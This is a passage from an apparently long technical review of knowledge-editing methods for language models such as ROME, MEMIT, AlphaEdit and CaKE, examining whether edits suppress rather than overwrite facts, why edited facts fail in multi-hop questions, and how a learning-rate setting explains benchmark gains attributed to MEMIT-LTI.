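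In LLaMA3 edited with ROME, switching off the attention heads that most strongly promoted the old answer lowered that answer's average probability from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent. Across three models and two editors, the old answer's probability fell by between 15.7 and 25.1 percentage points, but the old answer always remained more probable than the new one.

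The researchers also split each head's output matrix into singular vectors, the directions in which the matrix can write. For one head in layer 31, the most influential tenth of these directions placed the old answer among the top five tokens in 73.5 per cent of cases, and the new answer in 1.5 per cent. They conclude that these directions contain the original knowledge. But a head that copied "Biden" from the opening text would produce the same pattern, because its input determines how strongly it uses each direction.

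A related experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers trained LLaMA3.2-3B to stop answering questions about chosen topics, then used an automated search to find strings of tokens that brought the answers back. The strings did not have to contain the answer, though they could have contained parts of it. Removing the most influential tenth of the directions lowered the average probability of the old answer from 54.0 to 29.0 per cent.

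### What the update leaves in place

ROME's formula gives a simpler reason why an old answer might return. It adds a term to the old matrix W, so the output for any key q after the edit is

W′q = Wq + s(v − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

Here s is the whitened similarity between q and the edited key k, scaled so that s = 1 when q = k. In that case the old output cancels and only the new value v remains. Suppose a rephrased subject produces a key with s = 0.4, and that before the edit the layer gave the same output, Wk, for both keys. After the edit, the output for the rephrased subject is 0.6Wk + 0.4v, which is still mostly the old one.

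Yan and colleagues therefore describe editing as adding to the stored knowledge without replacing it. Placing an unrelated 512-token passage before the subject lowered the similarity to between 0.2 and 0.9, generally a smaller drop than rephrasing the subject caused. With LLaMA2-7B, ROME's success rate was 100 per cent on the original prompts, 89.8 per cent after an unrelated passage, 61.0 per cent with a rephrased subject and 13.0 per cent with the subject's tokens shuffled.

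The change in the key may also explain the first cause of superficial editing. Text before the subject alters the subject's key, so the edited matrix contributes less of the new value and the new answer builds up more slowly. The change in the key does not explain why later attention heads promote the old answer.

An edit is better described as an addition to the matrix than to the layer's output, because none of the old output remains for the exact key k. If the model can still recover the old answer when the subject produces that key, other parts of the model must supply the information.

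### One mask for thousands of edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* tests for suppression by deleting weights from edited models. The researchers used a binary mask, a grid with the same shape as the edited matrix, in which a one keeps the weight at that position and a zero deletes it.

The researchers edited GPT-2 XL with ROME 3,000 times, starting each time from the original model, and trained a single mask on all 3,000 edited matrices. They trained the mask to make the old answer more probable than the new one, delete no more than 10 per cent of the weights, and keep the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model. They then applied it to 1,700 other edits from the same ten relations. If each edit depended on its own set of weights, a mask trained on some facts should not reverse edits to others.

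The researchers repeated the experiment with two other models and with MEMIT. For MEMIT they edited 1,000 facts in one batch, masked only one of the edited layers and tested the mask on a different batch of 1,000. The table gives the results, in per cent, for edits not used in training.

| Editor and model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Old answer more probable than new | Same first choice as the unedited model |
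|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Without the mask, the edited models rated the old answer as more likely than the new one in at most 7.2 per cent of cases. The unedited GPT-2 XL rates the true answer as more likely in only about 78 per cent of CounterFact records, so if this sample is typical, a score of 82 per cent is about what completely reversing the edits would give. The last column is the stricter test, because a mask that only weakened the new answer would not usually restore the model's original first choice.

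On ten relations that were absent from its training, the mask still reversed 77 per cent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in LLaMA-3.2. The drop from 79 per cent in LLaMA-3.2 suggests that that model's mask partly depends on the relation.

A mask trained on one set of facts can't contain the answers to another set, so the edited model must still hold enough information to produce many of the old answers. This is good evidence for suppression. That hypothesis could have failed this test, because the mask might have reversed only the edits it was trained on.

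### Where the surviving information is

The mask does not show that the old fact survives in the edited matrix, because deleting a weight removes both the edit's change and the original weight. In the two-dimensional example, the edit turned the identity matrix into [0 0; 2 1], which sends the key (1, 0) to the new value (0, 2). Deleting the 2 removes the new value, but the key then produces (0, 0), not its old output (1, 0). If a whole model returned to the old answer after such a deletion, the answer would have to come from somewhere other than the edited matrix.

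The researchers also tried simpler rules for choosing which weights to remove, either by setting them to zero or by restoring their old values. Setting the 30 per cent of weights that the edit had changed most to zero reversed more than 90 per cent of edits. Rules that removed whole rows or columns had to remove 90 to 100 per cent of the matrix to do as well. If this row and column result also holds when the weights are set to zero, the model favours the old answer even when almost nothing is left of the edited matrix. Hase and colleagues' suggestion that several layers store the same fact would explain this.

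It is also doubtful that the mask works by removing the edit, since most of what it deleted came from the original weights. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's change had an average size of 18.47 over the whole matrix and 1.85 over the deleted positions. If these figures are Frobenius norms, as their size suggests, the mask removed only about 1 per cent of the squared size of the change.

The mask seems instead to alter how the layer responds. It deleted far more weights for some output dimensions than for others, and for one of GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions it deleted 74.6 per cent of them. After an edit, the values in this dimension differed from those in the original model, and the mask brought them back towards the original values. One mask can therefore counteract many edits even if ROME does not write them into the same few weights.

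### Whether edits work by attracting attention

The researchers who introduced the mask also argue that an edit adds an amplified signal to the residual stream, and that later attention layers focus on it so heavily that the model no longer produces the old fact. They call this overattention and regard it as the reason edits succeed.

Their evidence comes from splitting the score of an answer into parts. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score of a token t before the model turns scores into probabilities is approximately

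score(t) ≈ uₜ · x₀ + Σ uₜ · aₗ + Σ uₜ · mₗ

where uₜ is the output vector for the token, x₀ is the input vector at the last position, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer l. The approximation ignores the rescaling before the final step.

In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer contributed 4.55 to the new answer after a ROME edit, about 35 times the baseline of 0.13. Attention in later layers then contributed much more to the new answer than it had to the old answer in the original model, while the contributions of later MLP layers changed little. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution rose only modestly, but attention's contribution rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced similar increases, and the mask removed most or all of them.

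After a ROME edit, the new answer dominates more clearly in GPT-2 XL than in LLaMA-3.2. Its average probability was 0.87 in GPT-2 XL but only about 0.0002 in LLaMA-3.2. Before the edit, the old answer's average probability in LLaMA-3.2 was about 0.00002.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, followed a single edit through GPT-2 Medium. They cut connections between components one at a time to find those the model needed for a fact, which they call the fact's knowledge circuit. Before the edit, one attention head in layer 15 attended to the word "controller" in the prompt and passed on "controller". After ROME had inserted "Intel" as the answer, the same head passed on "Intel". When the edit was made by fine-tuning the first layer instead, that layer's MLP strongly promoted "Intel" by itself. With either method, the edited model also answered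 "Intel" when asked who had created Windows Server.

Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may leave the stored fact alone and merely add signals to the circuit. Their example is better evidence for the added signal than for the intact fact, because they observed the new signal but did not test what remained in storage. The example also suggests that the attention heads are doing their ordinary job. Heads of this kind carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt for unedited facts too, and would carry "Intel" in the same way once the edit had put it at the subject.

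#### Contribution and attention weight

The contribution from attention can be large even if the model doesn't attend more to the subject. A head multiplies the information from each position by an attention weight, which is how much the head attends to that position. Suppose a head gives the subject a weight of 0.2, and the information there would add 0.5 points to the score of "Paris" at full weight. The contribution is 0.1. If an edit raises the 0.5 to 10, the contribution rises to 2, although the weight is still 0.2. The split into parts therefore can't establish overattention unless the attention weights are also measured.

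In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made such a measurement on GPT-J to explain why an edited model sometimes gives the new answer to other questions when the prompt mentions the edited subject. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York may also give "New York" as the tower's colour. On questions about unrelated properties of the subject, the model preferred the true answer to the edited one in 79.7 per cent of cases before editing and 11.9 per cent after ROME edits. The usual locality score fell only from 82.4 to 79.5 per cent.

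The unwanted answer was more probable when the attention weights at the end of the prompt had shifted more. The correlation was 0.62 for questions about the subject's other properties and 0.49 for a second test, in which the new fact preceded a question about a different subject. The researchers then restored the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model. This lowered the probability of the unwanted answer by 54.0 per cent in one test and 89.6 per cent in the other, so the shift in attention causes much of this side effect.

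Wang and colleagues used the finding to modify editors, adding a penalty that restrains the heads whose attention shifts most towards the edited subject. Performance on the two tests improved by up to 130.9 and 295.8 per cent, while edit success fell by only 0.19 per cent.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that excessive attention makes edits succeed, because restraining it should then have prevented many edits from working. The penalty applies only to selected heads, so some of the extra attention may remain. But both sets of results fit a simpler account, in which ordinary attention to the subject is enough to produce the new answer and the extra attention mainly disrupts answers to other questions. One could test this by restoring the original attention weights while the model answers the edited question. If the model still gave the new answer, the edit would not need the extra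 attention.

### Editing with the mask in place

The researchers also applied the trained mask to GPT-2 XL while ROME was making new edits, and the success rate dropped from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that the mechanism the mask blocks is necessary for edits to succeed.

That conclusion is too strong, because 38 per cent of the edits still worked. Also, ROME computes its change for a complete matrix, so deleting any tenth of the weights could upset the calculation and cause some or all of the drop. Deleting a random tenth of the weights instead would show how much of the drop comes from this.

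The researchers also suggest using such a mask to protect openly released models against malicious edits. At these rates, more than a third of the edits would get through, and an attacker could try another layer.

### Other editors, and recovery without changing weights

The mask experiments originally covered only ROME and MEMIT. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) extended them to AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and another editor, CoME. In GPT-2 XL, a mask restored the original first choice for 78 per cent of the test facts after AlphaEdit edits and 79 per cent after RECT edits. AlphaEdit's projection therefore does not make its edits harder to reverse.

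Their own method, MEMENTO, does not change the edited weights. It trains 16 input vectors, placed before the prompt in place of ordinary tokens, to bring back the old answers to 1,000 edited facts. The researchers then tested the same vectors on 1,000 other edited facts. Across five editing methods and three models, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 80.1 per cent of cases. The reported gain over the mask implies that the mask reached about 73 per cent. A version that used ordinary text instead of trained vectors reached 49.0 per cent.

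Some of these matches may not be recoveries, because between 3 and 15 per cent of the edits had failed, depending on the editor and the model. The approach also raised the number of correct answers from unedited models by 53.9 per cent, so the trained vectors do more than undo edits.

MEMENTO may work for the same reason Yan and colleagues give for failures with rephrased subjects. Anything placed before the subject can change its key, and training may have produced vectors that move keys away from the ones the editor used. The edited matrix would then produce outputs close to those it gave before the edit. Measuring s with and without the 16 vectors would test this explanation.

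Whatever the mechanism, the result matters to anyone who edits a model to remove personal information, a use that Baser and colleagues mention. For that purpose, it is not enough for the model to stop giving the information in reply to ordinary questions.

A model can also retain information about a fact it no longer answers correctly, even when nobody has tried to replace that fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) studied models that learn facts one after another. After twenty additions, the original fact was still detectable in the probabilities the model assigned, even when the model answered wrongly. The paper also cites earlier work in which researchers recovered supposedly deleted facts from a model's internal vectors or by rephrasing the question.

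### How much survival is built in

Some of these experimental results follow from how the editors are designed. A ROME edit depends on only one direction of the input, so in GPT-2 XL it does not change the output for any key in the remaining 6,399 dimensions. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are also designed to preserve old outputs. We should therefore expect most of the old matrix to survive.

Anyone who has the original matrix can also reverse an edit simply by subtracting the change. The mask and MEMENTO experiments are more informative because a single intervention works on facts it was not trained on, without the original weights or the old answers to those facts. Baser and colleagues cite a related method by Youssef and colleagues, who found that the edit is concentrated in the largest singular directions of the edited matrix and reversed edits by leaving those directions out.

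*One Mask to Rule Them All* regards suppression as a fundamental limit of these editors and uses it to explain why edits often fail on chained questions. There is probably some limit, because an editor that changes one or a few layers, and preserves as many of their outputs as it can, is unlikely to remove a fact that the model can also retrieve through other layers.

It is less clear how much of the recovered information comes from memory. Some old answers are easy to guess from the subject's name, such as the country of the Autonomous University of Madrid. A mask or a trained prefix might bring out such an answer even in a model that had never learned the fact. Researchers could check this by training two small models on invented facts, leaving one fact out of the second model's training data. They would then edit the fact in the first model, insert the same new answer into the second,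 and try to recover the old answer from both. Only the difference between the two recovery rates would measure what the edit had failed to overwrite.

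## Why edited facts often fail in multi-hop questions

An edited model can state a new fact when asked for it directly, yet fail to use it when answering a question that depends on it. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

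The question about Picasso is a multi-hop question, one that requires chaining two or more facts together. The first hop leads from Picasso to Spain, and the second from Spain to its capital. Researchers call Spain the bridge entity, and the model has to supply it because the question doesn't name it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) gives the example that a model can't say which country the world's tallest building is in without first identifying the Burj Khalifa.

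### From single facts to chains

Zhong and colleagues built the MQuAKE benchmark in 2023 to test edited facts in questions of two to four hops. Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits to test whether other facts that follow from an edit change with it. Both groups found that editing methods that handled single facts well usually failed to update other answers that depended on those facts.

Later tests of the same kinds of editor gave similar results. Yao, Fang and colleagues (*CaKE*, 2025) edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, then asked it the multi-hop questions in MQuAKE and the single-fact questions that make up each chain. After ROME edits, the model answered 86.8 per cent of the single-fact questions but only 17.6 per cent of the multi-hop questions. The figures were 76.3 and 11.5 per cent for MEMIT, and 66.1 and 10.1 per cent for AlphaEdit.

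Occasional errors at each hop can't explain such a large drop. If each hop succeeded independently 86.8 per cent of the time, the model would answer about 65 per cent of three-hop questions correctly. Editing is not the only cause, because the unedited model also answered far fewer multi-hop questions correctly (27.0 per cent) than single-fact ones (79.0 per cent), presumably measured against the original facts. An explanation therefore has to begin with how unedited models chain facts.

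### Two lookups at different depths

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) wrote 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed the prompts it could still complete correctly when the song's title or the word "performer" was left out, because it could have guessed those answers.

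To find where each entity appears in the model, they copied a vector from the run into a second prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at the token "Imagine", at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly. The final answer first appeared at the last token of the prompt, at layer 13.5 on average. Between those layers, attention carried information from "Imagine" to the last token. The order was the same in all six models, although the method detected the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in only 41 to 78 per cent of cases.

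The researchers also looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked about each fact separately. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared about three layers later in these cases. They suspected that the second lookup then began in layers that no longer held the necessary fact. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer and ran the model from there, so that the vector passed again through layers that might hold the fact. This corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. These rates are generous because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked, and a 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs.

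Zhang and colleagues found the same order in GPT-J. At the last token, information about the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17, and information about the answer in layers 21 to 24. Weakening the signal for the bridge entity's name in layers 17 to 19 made the answer less probable, but weakening the signal for an unrelated word did not. A similar experiment on MLP outputs suggested that the model looks up the second fact in layers 17 to 21.

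This explains the answer "Madrid". MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, and the edit responds to the key those layers produce when the model processes the word "Spain". The question about Picasso doesn't contain that word. By the time the vector at the last token carries information about Spain, it has already passed the edited layers. The later MLP layers, which the edit didn't change, then supply the old capital. This explanation requires that the model can retrieve the same fact from both early and late layers, as Hase and colleagues had suggested when they found that ROME works at many depths.

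### When the edit changes the first hop

If this account is right, an editor that changes an early layer should do better when the edited fact is the first hop, because the question then names the fact's subject, and one that changes a late layer should do better when the edited fact is the second hop. Yao and colleagues compared ROME, which they applied to layer 5, with WISE, a method that keeps its edits in extra weights in a late layer. The table shows performance on multi-hop questions, in per cent.

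| Editor and model | First hop edited | Second hop edited |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, LLaMA3-8B | 16.7 | 7.8 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| WISE, LLaMA3-8B | 49.9 | 67.4 |
| WISE, Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 33.6 |

All four comparisons go in the predicted direction, though the difference is small for ROME in Qwen2.5. *ACE*, which proposes another editing method based on how models chain facts, also reports that edits fail most often when they concern an intermediate subject that doesn't appear in the question.

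ROME also failed on more than 80 per cent of the questions when it had edited the first hop, and the order of the layers does not explain these failures. In that case the edited layer receives the right key, and the later layers only have to look up an unedited fact about the new bridge entity.

Edited facts may fail in multi-hop questions partly because of how ROME finds its value vector. The search favours any vector that makes the model produce the new answer, even if later layers can't use that vector to retrieve another fact. The model may then give the bridge entity as its final answer. For example, if an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which university the founder attended. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models with 7 to 9 billion weights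 assigned a higher probability to the edited object than to the correct answer to a multi-hop question. The rate was 5 to 14 per cent before editing and 30 to 41 per cent after ROME edits.

First-hop edits sometimes fail less often. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues selected two-hop questions that LLaMA3 could answer even without the first relation. After AlphaEdit changed the first fact, the model gave the updated final answer in about 65 per cent of cases.

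### Training on chained examples

Zhang and colleagues based a method called IFMET directly on their explanation of the failure. It makes the usual edit in shallow layers, then a second edit in deeper layers using a two-hop prompt that leads to the edited subject without naming it.

Yao and colleagues found other problems besides late lookups. They examined questions whose second fact LLaMA3 never used successfully in any chain, although it could recall both facts separately. The bridge entity was detectable at the last token in only 17.7 per cent of these cases, compared with 67.8 per cent when the model answered correctly. In another group of failures, the bridge entity usually reached the last token, but the answer often did not follow. They concluded that information about the bridge entity may not reach the last token, or may be too weak when it does.

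CaKE trains the model on short puzzles about the new fact. Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. In one puzzle, three people wear different colours and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green, so the edited fact is the second hop. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and the model must give the page that mentions the person's country, so the edited fact is the first hop. Because the colours and page numbers are invented, the puzzles don't give away the answers to the benchmark questions. The training uses LoRA on the MLP layers throughout the model.

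The results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct are percentages on two versions of MQuAKE, one with counterfactual edits and one with facts that changed over time.

| Method | Multi-hop, counterfactual | Multi-hop, real changes |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 11.5 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| IFMET | 23.2 | 46.1 |
| LoRA on plain statements | 27.6 | 66.0 |
| CaKE | 57.3 | 81.4 |

IFMET's advantage over MEMIT supports the two-lookup account, though Yao and colleagues had to write their own version of IFMET because its code was not available. IFMET's second edit also uses two-hop prompts, so some of the benefit may come from the prompts rather than the deeper layers.

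This problem is more serious for CaKE. Both CaKE and the LoRA baseline fine-tune the model, and the main difference is that CaKE's training text contains chained examples. Yao and colleagues did not compare their puzzles with chained examples written without knowledge of the model's internals. Someone who knew only that edited models fail at chained questions might well have trained them on chained questions. The circuit analysis did suggest putting the new fact in both positions, but it didn't tell the researchers which layer to edit. They train all the layers because, they write, the best one is still hard to determine. CaKE's results are therefore only weak evidence that the circuit analysis helps, though they are good evidence that chained examples do.

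The benefit is also smaller in a larger model. On the counterfactual questions with LLaMA3-70B, LoRA on plain statements reached 53.2 per cent and CaKE reached 65.4 per cent, a gap of 12 points instead of 30.

### Restricting the edit to a circuit

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, use circuit analysis to decide which weights to change. Their method, MCircKE, compares a prompt about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country with the same prompt about Lionel Messi. It then scores each connection between two components of the model:

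score = (signal in the first run − signal in the second run) × average gradient

MCircKE averages the gradient over five steps between the two inputs, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important connection. It keeps the highest-scoring connections (4,000 in GPT-2 Large) and applies LoRA only to the components they link.

Zhao and colleagues tested MCircKE with a plain statement of the new fact, both alone and with CaKE's chained examples added. The table shows multi-hop accuracy on MQuAKE, in per cent.

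| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.0 | 12.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 |
| LoRA in the whole model | 24.1 | 25.6 | 9.8 | 31.2 |
| CaKE | 35.0 | 40.5 | 56.3 | 35.4 |
| MCircKE, plain statement | 50.4 | 49.0 | 59.3 | 46.2 |
| MCircKE, with CaKE's examples | 47.3 | 49.4 | – | – |

MCircKE did better than CaKE even though its training text had no chained examples, and adding them made little difference overall, so its advantage must come from the choice of which weights to train. A further comparison on 1,000 GPT-2 Large cases supports this. Multi-hop accuracy was 67.7 per cent when the researchers trained only the circuit, 39.3 per cent when they trained the whole model, and 15.1 per cent when they trained a random set of connections as large as the circuit.

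The random set is a weak control because it also failed to insert most of the facts, and the model answered only 26.4 per cent of the single-fact questions. Training the whole model is a better comparison because it reached 61.4 per cent on those questions, close to the circuit's 73.2 per cent. The multi-hop scores in this experiment almost match the two-hop scores from the main test, so the 1,000 cases were probably two-hop questions. MCircKE has its largest advantage on two-hop questions. On four-hop questions in GPT-2 Large, it scored 41.5 per cent, barely more than CaKE's 40.4 per cent.

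MCircKE also uses chained questions to find the circuit. The researchers join the facts of a benchmark item into a chained prompt, so the method selects weights using the kind of chain on which they later test the model. Because the prompt's target is the old answer, the new one doesn't leak. But someone who edits a model in practice can't know every question that will depend on the new fact. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different items overlap much more than random sets of components do, and they suggest reusing circuits to save computation. If a circuit found with one chain also worked for other chains through the same fact, this would show that the method doesn't depend on knowing the question.

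Even the ranking of existing methods is uncertain. On the same version of MQuAKE, Yao and colleagues reported 63.1 per cent for CaKE and 8.8 per cent for ROME in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Zhao and colleagues reported 35.4 per cent for CaKE and 39.0 per cent for ROME in a model they call Qwen2.5-7B. The model variant, the prompts or the settings may have caused the difference. Any of these would mean that multi-hop scores depend heavily on details other than the editing method.

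### What the edit data leave open

Ye and colleagues explain the failures differently, arguing that the data used for an edit cannot determine how the edited model will answer a chained question.

Suppose the edit data consist of the sentence "The capital of Spain is Hartford". Two models complete it with "Hartford" with probability 1, but one answers the question about Picasso with "Hartford" and the other with "Madrid". Both fit the data perfectly because the question is not in the edit data, and further training on the same sentence would not favor either model. Ye and colleagues call this non-identifiability. The editor's inductive biases determine which of the many possible models it produces. These biases include everything besides the edit data that steers the editor towards one solution, such as the original weights and the choice of layers to change.

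A bias can also have a different effect from the one its designers intended. MEMIT writes the new answer at the subject's last token, so an edit meant to teach the model that the capital of Spain is Hartford may instead teach it to say "Hartford" whenever Spain comes up. In three models, MEMIT edits made the new answer more probable than the right one in 70 to 75 per cent of questions about other properties of the edited subject, compared with 18 to 21 per cent of questions about the same property of other subjects. Ye and colleagues add that an ordinary setting such as the learning rate can matter more than a carefully designed constraint.

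The argument is sound, but it applies to any system that learns from a limited number of examples. It shows that success on chained questions is not guaranteed, but it can't be used to predict which edits will fail. The account of the two lookups is more specific and is compatible with the argument, because an editor that changes only early layers favours solutions in which the later layers still produce "Madrid". The argument also gives a reason why CaKE's puzzles help. Adding chained questions to the edit data rules out some of the models that ignore the new fact in such questions.

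### Edited models in a chat

Most tests of multi-hop questions check whether the model gives the answer immediately, often by completing an unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues instead asked edited models the questions in the standard chat format, without telling them to reason. They made one edit at a time. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each reply from 0 to 5 on whether it reasoned from the new fact to the right conclusion, and the researchers converted the average scores to a 100-point scale.

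| Editor | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 25.2 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 49.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 47.4 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

ROME's average score on Qwen3.5-9B was 65.8, but most replies were either very good or very bad, with 56.7 per cent receiving full marks and 24.2 per cent receiving zero. In 81.3 per cent of the correct replies, the model worked through the first hop and then the second. For example, after using MEMIT to change Wanne-Eickel Central Station's country from Germany to Switzerland, the researchers asked Qwen3.5 for the official languages of the station's country. It said the station was in Switzerland and then named German, French, Italian and Romansh. It also invented a location for the station in the canton of Aargau.

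The judge's scores seem reliable, since they had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of 100 replies. But they don't show how much of the earlier failure was due to the test format. When Ye and colleagues asked the models the same questions without the chat format, they measured how often the edited object was more probable than the right answer, which can't be compared with the judge's scores. They also conclude that more capable models make better use of edits. The results for ROME and MEMIT fit this, but fine-tuning did better in the smallest model than in Llama or Mistral, and four models are too few to be sure.

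### Why writing out the steps helps

If the account of the two lookups is correct, reasoning step by step should help a shallow edit. Once the model has written that Picasso was a citizen of Spain, it processes the word "Spain" from the first layer upwards, so the edited layers receive a key similar to the one used for the edit. The second hop becomes an ordinary question about the capital of Spain, which the edited model can answer. Biran and colleagues expected writing out the reasoning to improve multi-hop answers far more than their own intervention did. Yao and colleagues also note that it breaks a chain into simpler questions.

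The two explanations therefore make different but compatible predictions. The order of the lookups implies that a shallow edit to the second hop should fail more often than one to the first when the model answers immediately, and that this difference should shrink when the model writes out the steps. The argument by Ye and colleagues implies that immediate answers should vary with details of the editing procedure that don't affect the edited fact, and that written reasoning should succeed whenever the model knows both facts and can combine them. The comparison of ROME and WISE supports the prediction about immediate answers to first-hop and second-hop edits, and the chat results fit the prediction about written reasoning.

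The chat experiment has not yet covered the hardest case for a shallow edit, where the edit concerns the second hop, as in the question about Picasso. In the examples that Ye and colleagues give, the edit concerns the first hop, because the question names the edited subject.

Written reasoning can also go wrong after the model recalls the edited fact. In one reply that scored zero, Qwen3.5 stated the edited fact, then took it back and answered from the original fact, as one might expect if the edit had only suppressed the original.

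## Benchmark scores that rise for reasons a method does not give

The critics' second premise is that a method's score can rise for reasons other than the one its designers give. One way to test this is to look for a simpler change that raises the score at least as much. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported such a change for MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT designed to stop edited models from giving the new answer to the wrong questions.

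### When the subject alone triggers the new answer

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces EVOKE, a benchmark for measuring this fault. One of its edits changes Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia. The benchmark then presents the prompt "The profession of Spike Hughes is", where the right answer is "musician". If the edited model assigns a higher probability to "Philadelphia" than to "musician", it shows subject overfitting.

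Ye and colleagues found that MEMIT edits to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B raised the rate of subject overfitting on such questions from 2–6 per cent to 70–75 per cent. The error rate on questions about the same relation of a different subject rose much less, from 10–16 per cent to 18–21 per cent.

MEMIT's design makes this likely because it writes the new fact at the subject's last token. The prompts "Spike Hughes originates from" and "Spike Hughes works as" are identical through that token, so the edited layers add the same vector for both. Only later layers can keep that vector from promoting "Philadelphia" as a profession.

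### Three constraints and one learning rate

Zhang and colleagues blamed the way the new vector is found, because the search strengthens the link between a prompt and its new answer without regard to how the model reaches that answer. They tried four general remedies for overfitting, including norm constraints and additional training data, and judged them ineffective. They then proposed Learn the Inference (LTI), which can be added to ROME or MEMIT.

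LTI relies on an unedited model's ability to use new information in its prompt. It adds three terms to the error that the search minimises, one for each stage in a three-stage account of how models recall facts. The terms keep the edited model's internal processing close to that of an unedited model that has the new fact in its prompt. The table shows subject overfitting in per cent, calculated from the published scores.

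| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| ROME | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| ROME-LTI | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| MEMIT | 74.0 | 82.3 |
| MEMIT-LTI | 61.8 | 70.1 |

LTI helped in every case, though most of the overfitting remained.

MEMIT-LTI kept MEMIT's learning rate of 0.5 for the search. Ye and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01 in plain MEMIT, which lacks MEMIT-LTI's three constraints, and compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Plain MEMIT did better on every measure they reported, including edit success and four kinds of overfitting.

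The learning rate sets how far each step of the search moves the vector. Many vectors make the new answer almost certain, and large steps can take the search to one far from anything the model normally produces. For example, if the search uses Adam, a common form of gradient descent, the first step changes every number in the vector by about the learning rate. Llama-3.1-8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a rate of 0.5 would move the vector by about 32 (0.5 × √4,096), and a rate of 0.01 would move it by about 0.64.

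MEMIT also has a norm clamp, which shortens the vector if its length exceeds a set limit. To see what the clamp does, Ye and colleagues compared the vectors from 1,031 edits with those of the unedited model. At the high learning rate, the search tended to produce extremely long vectors. The clamp shortened them, but they were still well outside the normal range. At the low rate, the vectors resembled the unedited model's.

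A vector's excessive length could itself cause subject overfitting. A very long vector that promotes "Philadelphia" could outweigh the information about Spike Hughes's profession. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that edited layers with large outputs override the rest of the model.

Nearly all locate-then-edit methods, including PMET, PRUNE and AlphaEdit, inherited the high learning rate from ROME and MEMIT. The high rate caused no obvious problem, because the search still reached a low error and finished sooner, which made the methods look efficient.

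The comparison covers only one model. Ye and colleagues also allowed the low-rate search up to 100 steps instead of 25 to let it converge, and some of the benefit may come from the extra steps. They did not report results for MEMIT-LTI at the low rate, which would be the most useful comparison. If the three constraints still reduced overfitting there, they would be addressing a real cause that the high rate had partly hidden. If they made no difference, their original benefit probably came from keeping the vector closer to its normal range. The LTI scores published in 2024 are compatible with both explanations, as the second premise leads us to expect.

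This result also counts against methods built on an interpretability finding. MEMIT-LTI follows from an account of what happens inside the model, as critics of ad hoc improvement want. But its higher scores did not show that the account explained the improvement, and a setting unrelated to the account mattered more. The account of recall could still be correct.

The lower learning rate follows from a comparison of edited and normal vectors, so it is not an ad hoc repair either. It leads to the prediction that PMET, PRUNE and AlphaEdit would also overfit less at a lower rate. Three of the researchers had helped develop MEMIT-LTI, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

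### Prompts that contain "not"

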